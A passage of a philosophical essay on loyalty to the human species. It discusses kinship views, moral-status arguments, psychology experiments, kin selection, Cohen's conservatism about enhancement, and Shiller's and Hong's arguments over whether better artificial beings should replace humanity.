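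McMahan adds that loyalty to our species does more harm than good overall, because the disabled humans who benefit are so few compared with the animals who suffer from our indifference. This argument is weaker, because people can be loyal to their species without being indifferent to animals. Wertheimer points out that many people who favour humans have been vegetarians on principle.

### People who might have been persons

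Some philosophers try to give disabled humans a higher status that even a Martian would have to recognise. Carl Cohen and others argue that every human being has this status because they belong to a kind whose nature is to be rational. McMahan tests this argument with the doctrine of original sin. Suppose that all humans are sinful by nature and deserve to go to Hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God leaves the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. God would be unjust to damn her for belonging to a sinful kind. If we think God should judge her by what she is actually like, it is hard to see why individuals should get their status from the normal members of their kind.

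Kagan proposes a different basis, which he calls modal personism. A modal person is someone who is not a person but *could have been* one. A girl whose brain was damaged before birth might otherwise have grown up to reason and plan, whereas an ordinary dog never had that prospect. Kagan suggests that this gives the girl a higher status than the dog. He isn't sure the view can be defended, but thinks it deserves consideration.

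Kagan's view is not a form of kinship, because it would apply equally to a disabled Martian, whom a human would have to respect. The two views differ in a case where a treatment turns puppies into persons, but one puppy misses it because the vial breaks. If that puppy is compared with a human whose genes never allowed reason to develop, Kagan should apparently rank the puppy higher because it nearly became a person, while a kinship theorist would side with the human. Most people would also side with the human, whatever they say about what could have been, which suggests that a lost possibility isn't what they care about.

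David DeGrazia objects that even if a disabled person has been unlucky, bad luck seems an odd source of moral status. A man who nearly inherited a fortune has no claim to a rich man's privileges. Kagan could reply that we feel differently about someone who has lost the chance of a life like ours. But that feeling is usually pity, and we can pity a person without thinking that her misfortune makes her more important.

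### Jaquet on indirect defences

Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, argues that even if someone found a morally important property that all humans and no animals had, it wouldn't justify speciesism. He relies on a principle of concordance, according to which a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature.

His example is a planet with two races of aliens, the hairy, who are all happy, and the bald, who are all wretched. Rick, who is bald, gives more weight to the interests of bald aliens, but only because he thinks the interests of unhappy people count for more. He would stop favouring bald aliens if the hairy ones became unhappy too, so he isn't a racist. Another bald alien who favoured his own race for its own sake would be a racist. He couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that bald aliens were sadder, because their sadness wasn't his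 reason for favouring them.

This principle is very good at catching people in rationalisations. Someone who says that humans matter more because they can reason, but who would still favour them if they couldn't, hasn't given his real reason. But the principle concerns people's motives, and it doesn't show that favouring humans is wrong. A person who sincerely cared about reason, or about Kagan's lost possibilities, could treat nearly all humans better than nearly all animals, and Jaquet would not call her a speciesist.

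The principle is no objection to the kinship view, because kinship theorists say openly that they favour humans for being human. One of Jaquet's other arguments against them is that being human is a biological fact, like having two legs, and that biological facts in themselves have no moral significance. He also dismisses being born of human parents as irrelevant. But whether parentage matters is the point in dispute, and someone who thinks that a newborn has a claim on the people who conceived it will disagree with him.

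Jaquet borrows an image from Richard Dawkins for his other argument. A man holds his father's hand, the father holds his own father's hand, and so on back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, from whom another line leads forward to a living chimpanzee. Nobody could say where along the chain humans begin. Jaquet concludes that such an arbitrary boundary can't determine how much someone matters. It certainly can't justify a sharp difference, but kinship comes in degrees, and a kinship theorist could say that our loyalty fades gradually along the chain. However, it would then also fade among living humans, since some are much closer relatives than others.

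Two stories by Travis Timmerman help show which relation people have in mind. A baby called Anomaly has human parents and looks human, but a mutation has altered her DNA so much that she could never have children with a human. Irene was born human and still has human DNA, but Dr Moreau has made her look exactly like a dog. Each has the mental capacity of a dog. Timmerman argues that Anomaly isn't human if genes define the species, and Irene isn't if visible traits do, but that it would be absurd to think either matters less than other people. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, expects most people would insist that both are human. Descent would explain that answer, since both had human parents.

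Descent can't be the whole explanation. If scientists assembled a baby atom by atom, without parents or donated human cells, and she had a profound disability, nobody would feel free to experiment on her. People seem to treat either human parents or a human form as enough to rule that out. The kinship view accounts for Irene but not for the assembled baby, who resembles us without being related to us.

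### What people choose in experiments

Psychologists have also tried to separate species from mental capacity. In *Humans First* (2022), Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert, Guy Kahane and Nadira Faber report six studies with 2,217 participants. The researchers described humans alongside animals with equal or more advanced mental capacities, and asked participants whom people should put first. Most chose the humans, whether the descriptions concerned particular individuals or what was typical of each species.

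Other things being equal, participants also gave some extra weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they thought capacity mattered more among animals than among humans. This fits the common view that a clever chimpanzee matters more than a mouse, but a professor matters no more than her disabled brother.

Caviola and his colleagues also asked whether members of other species should favor their own. Many participants thought that every individual should put its own species first, as Nozick's lions would. Others tended to think that humans were worth more. The first group treated the reason as agent-relative and the second as agent-neutral, so even if most participants in such a study favor humans, it does not show that most people accept the kinship view. Participants may also have other motives, such as sympathy for the parents they imagine waiting at home for a severely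 disabled man.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, published in 2021 and titled after Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", studied harm. Across ten studies with 4,662 participants, people were readier to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans. The difference persisted even when the animals were described as able to suffer more and think better than some humans. Kinship could justify treating help for outsiders as less urgent, but not this greater readiness to harm them.

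Young children favor humans over animals less strongly than adults do. In two studies, Matti Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021) asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers up to a hundred. Almost all the adults would save one human over even a hundred animals. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs before one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn to rank humans so far above animals. That is the most likely explanation, though a trait that appears late, such as facial hair, can still be innate.

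A study by Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre (2019) seems at first to support the idea that lineage matters. About 3,500 people looked at pairs of photographs of different organisms. Some said which one's feelings they could understand better, and others said which one they would save. The longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, the less empathy and compassion people felt for it, until both levelled off at a minimum for the most distant relatives.

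But the participants couldn't see ancestry in the photographs. They could see eyes, limbs and faces, and our close relatives usually share more of these with us, which is how the researchers themselves explain the result. A better test would compare species where the closer relative looks less like us. Adult sea squirts, for example, look like small leathery bags stuck to rocks, and few people would save one over an octopus, even though sea squirts are more closely related to us.

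### Hamilton's rule and the whole species

Some people think biology supports their preference for humans. The essayist Arjun Panickssery, for example, appeals to a hardwired preference for our own kind. Natural selection does favour helping relatives, but the mathematics of kin selection does not support the idea that it also favours helping all humans, even more weakly.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Selection favours a gene for helping when

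r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose, b is the number the recipient can expect to gain, and r is their relatedness. Suppose that by helping you would have one fewer child and the recipient would have three more. For a full sibling r is ½, and ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours helping. For a half-sibling r is ¼, the product is only 0.75, and selection opposes it. For a stranger r is 0, so selection opposes helping however large the benefit.

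People often object that r can't be 0 for a stranger, because any two humans have more than 99 per cent of their DNA in common. But r is not the proportion of shared DNA. It measures how much *more* likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same version of a gene as the helper:

r = (s − p) / (1 − p)

In this formula, p is how common that version is in the population, and s is the chance that the recipient's copy of the gene matches the helper's. Take a version that makes up 90 per cent of all copies. Half the time, a sibling's copy comes from the same parental copy as yours and must match. The other half of the time it matches as often as a stranger's would. So s is ½ + (½ × 0.9), or 0.95. The results are:

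| Recipient | s | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.10 = ½ |
| Stranger | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 / 0.10 = 0 |

If the version were rare instead, with p at 0.1, the sibling's chance of a match would fall to 0.55, but r would still be ½ for the sibling and 0 for the stranger.

We subtract the average because selection depends on whether a gene becomes more common relative to its rivals. Imagine that 90 in every 100 people carry a gene for helping strangers. Nine in ten of the people they help will also carry it, the same share as in the whole population, so the help itself doesn't make the gene more common. But only carriers do the helping, and they have fewer children as a result, so the gene declines.

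Helping a dog raise puppies also makes no difference to which human genes spread, so Hamilton's rule gives no more reason to expect us to evolve to make sacrifices for a human stranger than for a dog. Under the rule, natural selection can favour helping neighbours in a small group whose members are more closely related to each other than to outsiders, though competition among those neighbours for food and mates may cancel the advantage. At most, that would explain loyalty to a clan, which has often meant hostility towards other humans.

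Evolution could still have made us care about human strangers in other ways. Helping a stranger benefits us if she is likely to return the favour, but that would not explain why we care about a disabled stranger who never could. A more promising explanation is that our ancestors evolved to respond to simple signs, such as a baby's face or cry, because the babies they met were often relatives. Although this response would have evolved because of shared lineage, likeness would trigger it, so we would respond to any creature that showed the signs, including a puppy.

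### Does explaining the belief undermine it?

A man who believes his bus leaves at noon only because he read it in a fortune cookie has no good reason to believe it, even if it is true. Debunking arguments in ethics have the same form. If a process would have led us to hold a moral belief whether or not it was true, our holding it is no evidence that it is true.

Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* applies this to the belief that human interests matter much more than the similar interests of animals, but attributes the belief more to eating habits than to evolution. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet regularly cause them great unnecessary harm. People find such conflicts uncomfortable and can relieve the discomfort by deciding that animals don't matter much. If that is largely why they hold the belief, it is no better supported than the belief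 about the bus time.

This probably explains part of what people think about pigs. It would also help explain the children's views, since they may not yet know that sausages come from pigs. It explains less about dogs and chimpanzees, which few people in Britain or America eat, but which participants in the 2021 studies also felt freer to harm than humans. And it does not directly apply to aliens or other successors, since people have never eaten them and so have no guilt about doing so.

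The argument is strongest against philosophers, such as Wertheimer, who treat the popularity of the belief as evidence for it. Wertheimer thinks that when nearly everyone believes something, we should presume it true until somebody finds a good objection. This presumption is reasonable if people reached the belief independently by thinking about it, but not if they all found it convenient for the same reason.

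Evolutionary debunking applies more widely, and its critics worry that it discredits too much. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has deeply influenced all kinds of human values. It presumably gave us our love for our children and our conviction that pain is bad, so an argument that discredited every value with an evolutionary origin would undermine Singer's position as much as Nozick's. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) reply that Sidgwick's principle of impartial concern survives, because evolution is unlikely to have favoured caring equally about strangers. They may be right, but the principle is of little use unless we also know what is good or bad for those strangers, and our belief that their pain is bad is as suspect in its evolutionary origin as our dread of our own.

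Whether an evolutionary explanation undermines loyalty to our own species depends largely on whether that loyalty is offered as evidence of human worth. Someone who believes humans are worth more than any other creature only because it seems so to her should worry that it would seem so even if it were false. A mother who learns that natural selection made her love her son has no such worry, because she never offered her love as evidence of his objective worth. People who think each species should put its own members first can make the same defence. A man whose dislike of foreigners had evolved could make it too, so it isn't sufficient. He and they still have to show that the relation they appeal to merits loyalty.

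Learning what causes a feeling can also show us that we were wrong about its object. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller finds that humanity has split into two species, the pretty, childlike Eloi and the pale Morlocks, who live underground and feed on them. The traveller sides with the Eloi because, however far their minds have declined, they have "kept too much of the human form not to claim my sympathy". He loathes the Morlocks even before he works out that they eat the Eloi. If kinship had moved him, he would have felt as much loyalty to the Morlocks, who are equally our descendants, at least until he made that discovery.

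## Enhanced descendants: keeping humanity as it is because it is ours

Unlike Wells's Morlocks, who did not choose what they became, real people might choose to change, and after several generations their descendants might no longer be human in any familiar sense. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional life goes far beyond what any human can now attain without new technology. He imagines someone celebrating a 170th birthday, stronger than ever, who listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. This person plays a game that combines dance, humour and faculties nobody has today, and still works hard to help people in trouble.

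Enhanced people would be our descendants, not strangers who had taken our place, and if Bostrom is right about their lives, they wouldn't be badly off. Anyone who still wished they had stayed human would need a reason to keep human beings as they are even when the alternative is better, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there was one.

### The pyramid and the family table

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen was a Marxist, and this conservatism is an attitude to valuable things, not a political programme.

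Suppose we could build a finer pyramid at Giza, but only by destroying the Great Pyramid and building on its site. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would replace it. Cohen would keep the old pyramid because he thinks we should value that particular object as well as its beauty, an attitude called particular valuing. Personal valuing covers things that may have no worth of their own. Pugh and colleagues, who supply both examples, describe a family that keeps a barely usable dining table because a dead relative built it, or because the family had memorable discussions around it.

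Particular valuing gives an agent-neutral reason, since a Martian tourist could see the case for sparing the pyramid. The family's reason to save the table is agent-relative, so the tourist would not share it.

Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. We have a certain kind of value, so there is reason to preserve us even if better creatures could take our place. We ourselves have an additional reason to preserve human beings, which is "that they are us".

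These reasons apply to some of our faults too. Cohen asked whether he would want genetic engineering to eliminate envy, and answered that he would not want to lose all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. He also imagined a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene "ghastly".

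Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, see an advantage in Cohen's argument over the usual appeals to human nature, because he doesn't have to explain why the results of blind evolution should be especially good. If evolution had made us very different, his argument would be a reason to keep that nature instead.

They also ask how much of Cohen's bias comes from history. Suppose Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying his David and reusing the material. Most people would keep the David. Now suppose he makes the Eve without touching the David and immediately thinks of a better statue he could make from the Eve. Destroying the Eve to make it seems much less objectionable. The Eve is beautiful and it exists, but nobody has had time to admire it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*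 (2021) likewise argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's examples, which leaves rather little for mere existence to explain.

It is also unclear what we would be preserving. The old pyramid disappears when it is exchanged, but no living person disappears when the next generation is born different. Only humanity itself would be lost, so Cohen's argument requires humanity to be something that can exist and perish, as a college can. David Hull's view that a species is an individual would make humanity such a thing. But individuals can change a great deal, as Lassie did in growing up from a puppy, and Hull's view doesn't settle which changes we should mourn.

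### Values that belong to a species

Nicholas Agar gives a different reason for staying human in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take our abilities far beyond the present human range. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, quotes Agar's principle of species-relativism, which holds that members of one species may be right to value certain experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Agar worries that radical enhancement would cut us off from experiences that give our lives meaning.

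A woman who trains for a year and finishes a marathon has achieved something. For a posthuman who never got tired, the same run might just be a way of getting to work. The posthuman would have other achievements, perhaps greater ones, but the runner can reasonably care about losing hers.

This gives her a reason not to become posthuman herself. It gives her much less reason to object to posthuman children, who would never have had a runner's pride to lose, and it doesn't show that their lives would be poor. If what is worth wanting varies by species, it would be a mistake to judge posthumans by their likeness to us. Species-relativism therefore undermines the standard claim, which judges a successor's life by our values.

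On a similar view, becoming posthuman would not be good for a human, just as becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover, because a plant does well by flourishing as the kind of plant it is. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person can take an interest in becoming something else. She has a reason to sleep while she is human, but that doesn't give her a reason to remain a creature that needs sleep.

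We want to keep some of our concerns, unlike the need for sleep, which we only want to satisfy while we have it. A man devoted to his wife would hate to become someone who didn't care about her. Bostrom accepts that commitments like this can make it bad for a particular person to become posthuman, but he thinks most of our commitments would survive the change and that we would fulfil many of them better. That is plausible for a commitment to finishing a novel, but less so for a couple's hope of growing old together if only one of them will age.

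### What partiality for humanity would protect

Pugh and colleagues think that Williams and Cohen were on to something but did not develop it far enough. They build what they consider the most promising case for an opponent of enhancement, starting from the shared history that lets a rescuer choose the human over the alien in the burning building:

1. This history gives humans some reason to favour one another.
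2. It also gives value to the features that humans developed in the course of it.
3. So we have some reason to preserve those features, even if changing them would be an improvement.

The last two steps turn partiality into an objection to enhancement. An opponent who argues this way can admit that human nature is an accident and that posthumans might live better.

The second step is the weak one. My history with my brother gives me a reason to help him, but not to preserve his stammer, even though he had it throughout our childhood. If he wants to be rid of it, my partiality is a reason to pay for the therapy. In the same way, partiality towards human beings might be a reason to help them become what they want to be. It gives us a reason to preserve their features only if we value those features as the family values its table, and many people don't value envy or bad eyesight that way.

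A history in common is also an odd reason to resist posthumans in particular, since their ancestors took part in all of it.

Pugh and colleagues themselves conclude that partiality can at most set limits on enhancement, partly because it gives way whenever the safety of persons is at stake. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued that advancing technology makes it ever more likely that a small group could destroy the human race, and that we may have to use technology to make people morally better to prevent this. If they are right, an attachment to our present moral character could hardly outweigh everyone's survival.

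Another reason is that some enhancements preserve what we are attached to. Ageing takes away people's hearing, memory and strength. In the 2013 paper's example, Edward's father dies at 72, regretting everything he had not done, and Edward takes a drug that will give him 30 more years without any decline. Cohen's bias would seem to support taking it, because although the drug makes Edward unlike any human who has ever lived to his age, it keeps him much more like his younger self.

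Cohen also held that justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. He was a luck egalitarian, which means he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck. As Pugh and colleagues point out, people's genes are a matter of luck if anything is, so Cohen's own principles may require some enhancement.

### Is it only a preference for the status quo?

A sceptic may suspect that all these arguments rationalise a dislike of change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable supply,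 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. It would be a strange coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias in arguments about enhancement. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask her whether lowering it would be better. If she says that this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Very few possible levels can be better than those on either side, so ours is unlikely to be one of them by chance. If she can't explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

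She might answer that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord reply that our brains evolved when food was scarce and a baby's large head endangered its mother, and that evolution selects for having descendants, not for living well. She might also object to the difficulty and expense of changing over, which may be a good reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. They think that for intelligence these burdens would be temporary and the benefit permanent.

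They concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. A cook who says that one grain of salt more or less would ruin the soup is probably biased towards her own recipe. If she says that ten times as much salt, or none at all, would ruin it, she is right. The test is therefore better at detecting bias in people who object to slightly cleverer descendants than in people who object to posthumans.

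Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a follower of Cohen can pass the test even for small changes. She can say that raising or lowering intelligence would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our ways of life, without claiming that the present level is the best one. Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job had good reason to prefer his original family, even if the new one was just as good.

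Nebel calls this a partial rescue because the reasons for enhancement may still be stronger. He argues that the preference is rational if Cohen is right, but doesn't try to prove that Cohen is right. The comparison with Job's children supports attachment to particular people more than attachment to a level of intelligence, since nobody has to die for the next generation to be cleverer.

Another of Bostrom and Ord's examples is harder for Cohen's followers to answer. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Everyone gets gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will gradually become cleverer than humans have ever been. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. Yet their way of life, like ours, developed around the old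 level of intelligence, so Cohen's principle seems to give them some reason to add more.

Cohen's followers could say that this reason exists but is very weak, in which case it must also be very weak when we are deciding whether to enhance ourselves. Or they could say that a way of life can survive an increase in intelligence. That answer is more sensible, but they then have to say which changes a way of life wouldn't survive.

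### Improving a thing and replacing it

Cohen faced the same problem over All Souls, an Oxford college. He did not want anyone to destroy it by reforming it to produce more research. He wanted it to keep its character, though not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues note that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing that character. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would damage it, however beautiful the tower was and however slowly it was built. They call a change organic if it respects a thing's existing value and doesn't break our sense of its history.

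Human beings have already changed in ways that few people regret. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations, and Steven Pinker has documented a long decline in violence. Pugh and colleagues think that Cohen's view gives us some reason to be wary of changes that are both sudden and radical. Their example is Robert Sparrow's suggestion that we could arrange for all babies to be girls, which might count as an improvement but would be a drastic break with human life so far. They admit that organic change is hard to define. It is harder to apply the idea to humanity than to a college, because people agree much less about what humanity is for.

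The distinction between improving and replacing also helps answer Williams's suspicion that people who want to improve humanity must despise it. Cohen observed that we want other people to love us as the particular bearers of our virtues, not merely as good specimens. A husband who leaves his wife for someone wittier has failed to love her in that way. But Pugh and colleagues describe a husband, Charles, whose pathological envy is wrecking his marriage. Therapy and anger-management classes have not helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. His wife can want him to take it because she loves him and wants to keep him. Even if Cohen would miss human envy, he could hardly ask Charles to stay envious for that reason.

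Charles is still there afterwards to enjoy the improvement. This is harder to say of enhancement between generations. If a couple use embryo selection to have a calmer child, they don't make any child calmer, because a different child is born. Enhancing a species in this way improves no individual, so we can't clear the couple of contempt for anxious people by pointing to someone they have helped. Their attitude to people who already exist is better evidence. If they adore their anxious teenager, for example, they don't despise anxious people.

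### When nobody is left to object

Suppose the change takes twenty generations. Each generation alters its children slightly, the children are glad of it, and no one ever feels that humanity has ended. The last generation is as different from us as Bostrom's 170-year-old is.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) explains Cohen's bias by our attachments. He argues that we become attached to things that form part of our lives, that severing an attachment is painful, and that this gives us a reason to favour things to which someone is attached. On this account, it is hard to see what would be wrong with our descendants gradually losing a human trait. Nobody would have to sever an attachment, because by the time the trait disappeared, those attached to it would have died and their descendants would be attached to something else.

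But each generation's approval is weak evidence when the changes affect what people approve of. If each generation made its children a little more placid and a little less curious, the children would be content, partly because they were too placid to mind. After twenty generations nobody would object, but most of us would still think something had gone badly wrong. Our objection would be to how those people lived, so it wouldn't apply to descendants who had become more curious than we are.

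Bostrom and Ord compare becoming posthuman to growing up. A child who becomes an adult changes profoundly and forgets much of what once mattered to her, and nobody thinks this is bad for her. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to mature as a misfortune. The comparison shows that a great change need not be a loss. It is less reassuring as a guide to what we should do, because adults can tell a child what adult life is like, but no one has been posthuman yet.

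Cohen could also accept Bostrom's remark. Nebel points out that if we have reason to preserve the valuable things that exist, then which of two things we should prefer can depend on which one we have. Humans would then have some reason to remain human, and posthumans would have the same reason to remain posthuman. These preferences are consistent, as when two families each prefer their own table. But the preference of someone who defends humanity on these grounds is no evidence that posthumans would be worse, since if he were posthuman he would have as much reason to resist becoming human.

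The living can rationally object in advance to a gradual transformation of humanity. They can teach their children to love human life as it is, but their objection doesn't bind the children. Similarly, a family has less reason to keep its table once the people who remember the conversations around it have died, and great-grandchildren who never sat at it may give it away without wronging anyone.

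### Making way for a better species

Cohen's reason might still matter if someone claimed that we had a *duty* to become posthuman. Rueda examines such a duty, starting from Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Applied to humanity as a whole, the principle suggests that we should create the successors who can expect the best lives. If those successors would be posthuman, we should use enhancement to produce them, even though eventually no humans would be left. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. Following it needn't involve killing anyone, since the last humans could die of old age and be survived by posthuman grandchildren.

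Classical utilitarians would find this hard to resist. If a posthuman life contained twice as much welfare as a human one, then six billion posthumans would have more of it than eleven billion humans. (Derek Shiller makes a similar case for artificial successors.) Rueda accepts that impartial benevolence points in this direction, but rejects the duty because of three objections:

- Replacement: many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, and one group might dominate or attack the other.
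- Justice between generations: people and laboratory animals would bear the costs now, for the sake of posthumans who might never exist if a nuclear war or an asteroid came first.
- Alignment: we don't know what posthumans would value, so we might work towards a paradise that they didn't want.

The first two are serious practical objections, but a utilitarian would simply include them in the calculation, and they would lose most of their force if enhancement became cheap, safe and popular. The alignment objection would remain, and Rueda uses Agar's species-relativism to support it. But if we know too little about posthumans to say their lives would be better than ours, we also know too little to say they would be worse, which makes the objection awkward for defenders of humanity.

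Our being human carries no weight in any of the three objections. It does in Cohen's reason, which may work better as a reply to a supposed duty to have better children than as an objection to enhancement. Pugh and colleagues allow partiality to count only after we have met our duties to persons. A couple who decide to have a human child when they could have had a posthuman one have not let any posthuman down. Someone who thinks, as the utilitarian R. M. Hare did, that merely possible people have an interest in existing will disagree. For everyone else, "we would like our children to be human" is a good enough answer to the supposed duty. It would not entitle the couple to stop their neighbours from choosing differently.

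## Better artificial beings in our place: impartial arguments and loyalty to one's own kind

The posthumans in Rueda's argument would at least have human ancestors who had chosen them as children. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacing ourselves with artificial creatures who have no human parents. Once we can design such creatures to live significantly better than humans and use resources more efficiently, Shiller thinks, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

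Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we like. They could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematical theorems. He admits that artificial consciousness is the controversial part, and he defends it only briefly, in a footnote. He argues there that if artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, creatures built from them should act as we do, and it would then be hard to deny that they had experiences.

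Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices. Evolution selected for survival, not happiness, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He sees no reason why every intelligent being must be like this. Many people worry about AI because they think nobody knows how to give a powerful mind the character its makers want. But that is a doubt about engineering, and anyone who relies on it will have no objection left if the engineers succeed.

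The moral premise is what Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. When we could make later generations much better off, and the cost to us would be comparatively small, we ought to do it, even if different people will be born as a result. His main argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to heat the planet for our own gain, even though our doing so also changes who will be born, so that the people who suffer will owe their existence to it.
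2. The wrong therefore can't consist in making particular people worse off than they would have been. It must consist in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more.
3. But failing to bring about a better future is also choosing one with less well-being over one with more.
4. So if we should avoid the hotter planet, we should also bring about the better future when it costs us little.

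Someone might reply that harming the future is worse than failing to improve it. Shiller answers that when the future depends so heavily on what we choose, there may be no default course from which to measure harm or improvement. He adds that nearly every large policy will have some bad effects in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything unless the good effects could outweigh them.

Shiller then compares replacement to Savulescu's principle that parents should have the child with the best prospects. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks it doesn't matter that the artificial one is made of silicon.

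His conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing replacement on living people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but not that refusing would be wrong. He finds it about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals on Earth too.

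The comparison with Savulescu's principle hides a large step. The principle tells a couple which of their *own* possible children to have, but it doesn't tell them to stay childless so that strangers can raise a happier child. Suppose a tribe is incurably prone to melancholy. Its members have good lives, but their neighbours' lives are much better, and the land can feed only so many people. Shiller's reasoning implies that it would be good and decent of the tribe to die out and leave the land to the neighbours, but most people would think the tribe needed no excuse for staying.

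Shiller could answer that the artificial beings would be *our* progeny, so we would be more like a couple choosing among their own children. But then it matters that the beings are ours, so he can't also treat attachment to one's own as a mere bias.

### The objection Shiller leaves out

Shiller replies to three objections. One is that imperfections give our lives depth, because an achievement means little if there was no chance of failure. He partly agrees, but he thinks it would be extraordinary luck if humans had just the right amount of misery. He points out that we don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency more. He adds that if gambling problems or failed romances do improve a life, designers can include them in the lives of artificial beings.

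Another objection is that we could use medicine to perfect human beings instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair human bodies. Even perfected humans would also need a lot of food and space. If their lives were as good as artificial ones, the remaining reason to replace them would be that the same resources could support more artificial beings. That is a reason only if it is better for there to be more happy beings, which many philosophers deny.

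The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as giant pandas do. Shiller replies that designers could produce much more variety with the same resources, and that humanity has been a disaster for natural diversity. He also doubts it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that if a species is worth preserving in itself, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough.

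An intelligent Martian could raise any of these objections, because each rests on something good about humans or their lives that anyone might value. Shiller never considers the objection that we have reason to prefer humans because they are *our* kind. He calls our attachment to the species understandable, but doesn't believe there is any weighty justification for it. In his conclusion he says that such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, subculture, race or species, and asks readers to set them aside.

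That list leaves out family and friends. It also fails to distinguish judging whether artificial beings would live better than we do from deciding what to do about it. We should set our attachments aside when we judge, but it doesn't follow that we should do so when we decide. A tennis umpire should forget that one of the players is her son while she is calling the lines, but she doesn't have to forget it when she decides whom to drive home. To extend impartiality to the decision, Shiller needs to show that attachment to humanity is like attachment to one's race rather than to one's son, and he only asserts this.

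Attachment might also count under Shiller's own principle, which applies only when we would lose comparatively little. For many people, the end of humanity would be a great loss however comfortably it came about. But Shiller expects the benefits to build up over every later generation, and almost any loss to the living is small compared with thousands of years of bliss. The condition therefore protects the living about as little as Scheffler's multiplier did.

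### Saving humanity by arithmetic

In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) tries to justify preserving humanity without appealing to loyalty. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that only well-being has value and that we should judge acts only by their consequences. He thinks there may be other reasons to keep humanity going, but he would like utilitarians to support its survival too.

Impartial arguments have trouble ruling out the replacement of humans by artificial beings. Suppose that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with a hundred times as much well-being. If we replace the humans one at a time, each step raises both total and average well-being, so by either measure the best world has no humans in it. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the person replaced is no longer there to receive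 it.

Hong's solution is to give the extra weight to groups. The value of a world is then

g(A) + g(H),

where A is the total well-being of the artificial beings, H is the total well-being of the humans, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. A group that already has a great deal of well-being therefore adds less to the world's value by getting more. Hong uses the square root as an example. If each 1 per cent of resources produces 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 units for artificial beings, the results are:

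| Humans' share of resources | H | A | √A + √H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 316.23 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | 99,900 | 316.39 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 50,000 | 230.68 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The best share of resources for humans is about 0.1 per cent. That might be plenty if the resources are the whole universe's, as Hong has in mind, but not if they are only the Earth's. Keeping humanity also makes the world better by only about one part in two thousand. Shiller was already willing to keep a few humans for the sake of diversity, so the two philosophers barely disagree about what to do.

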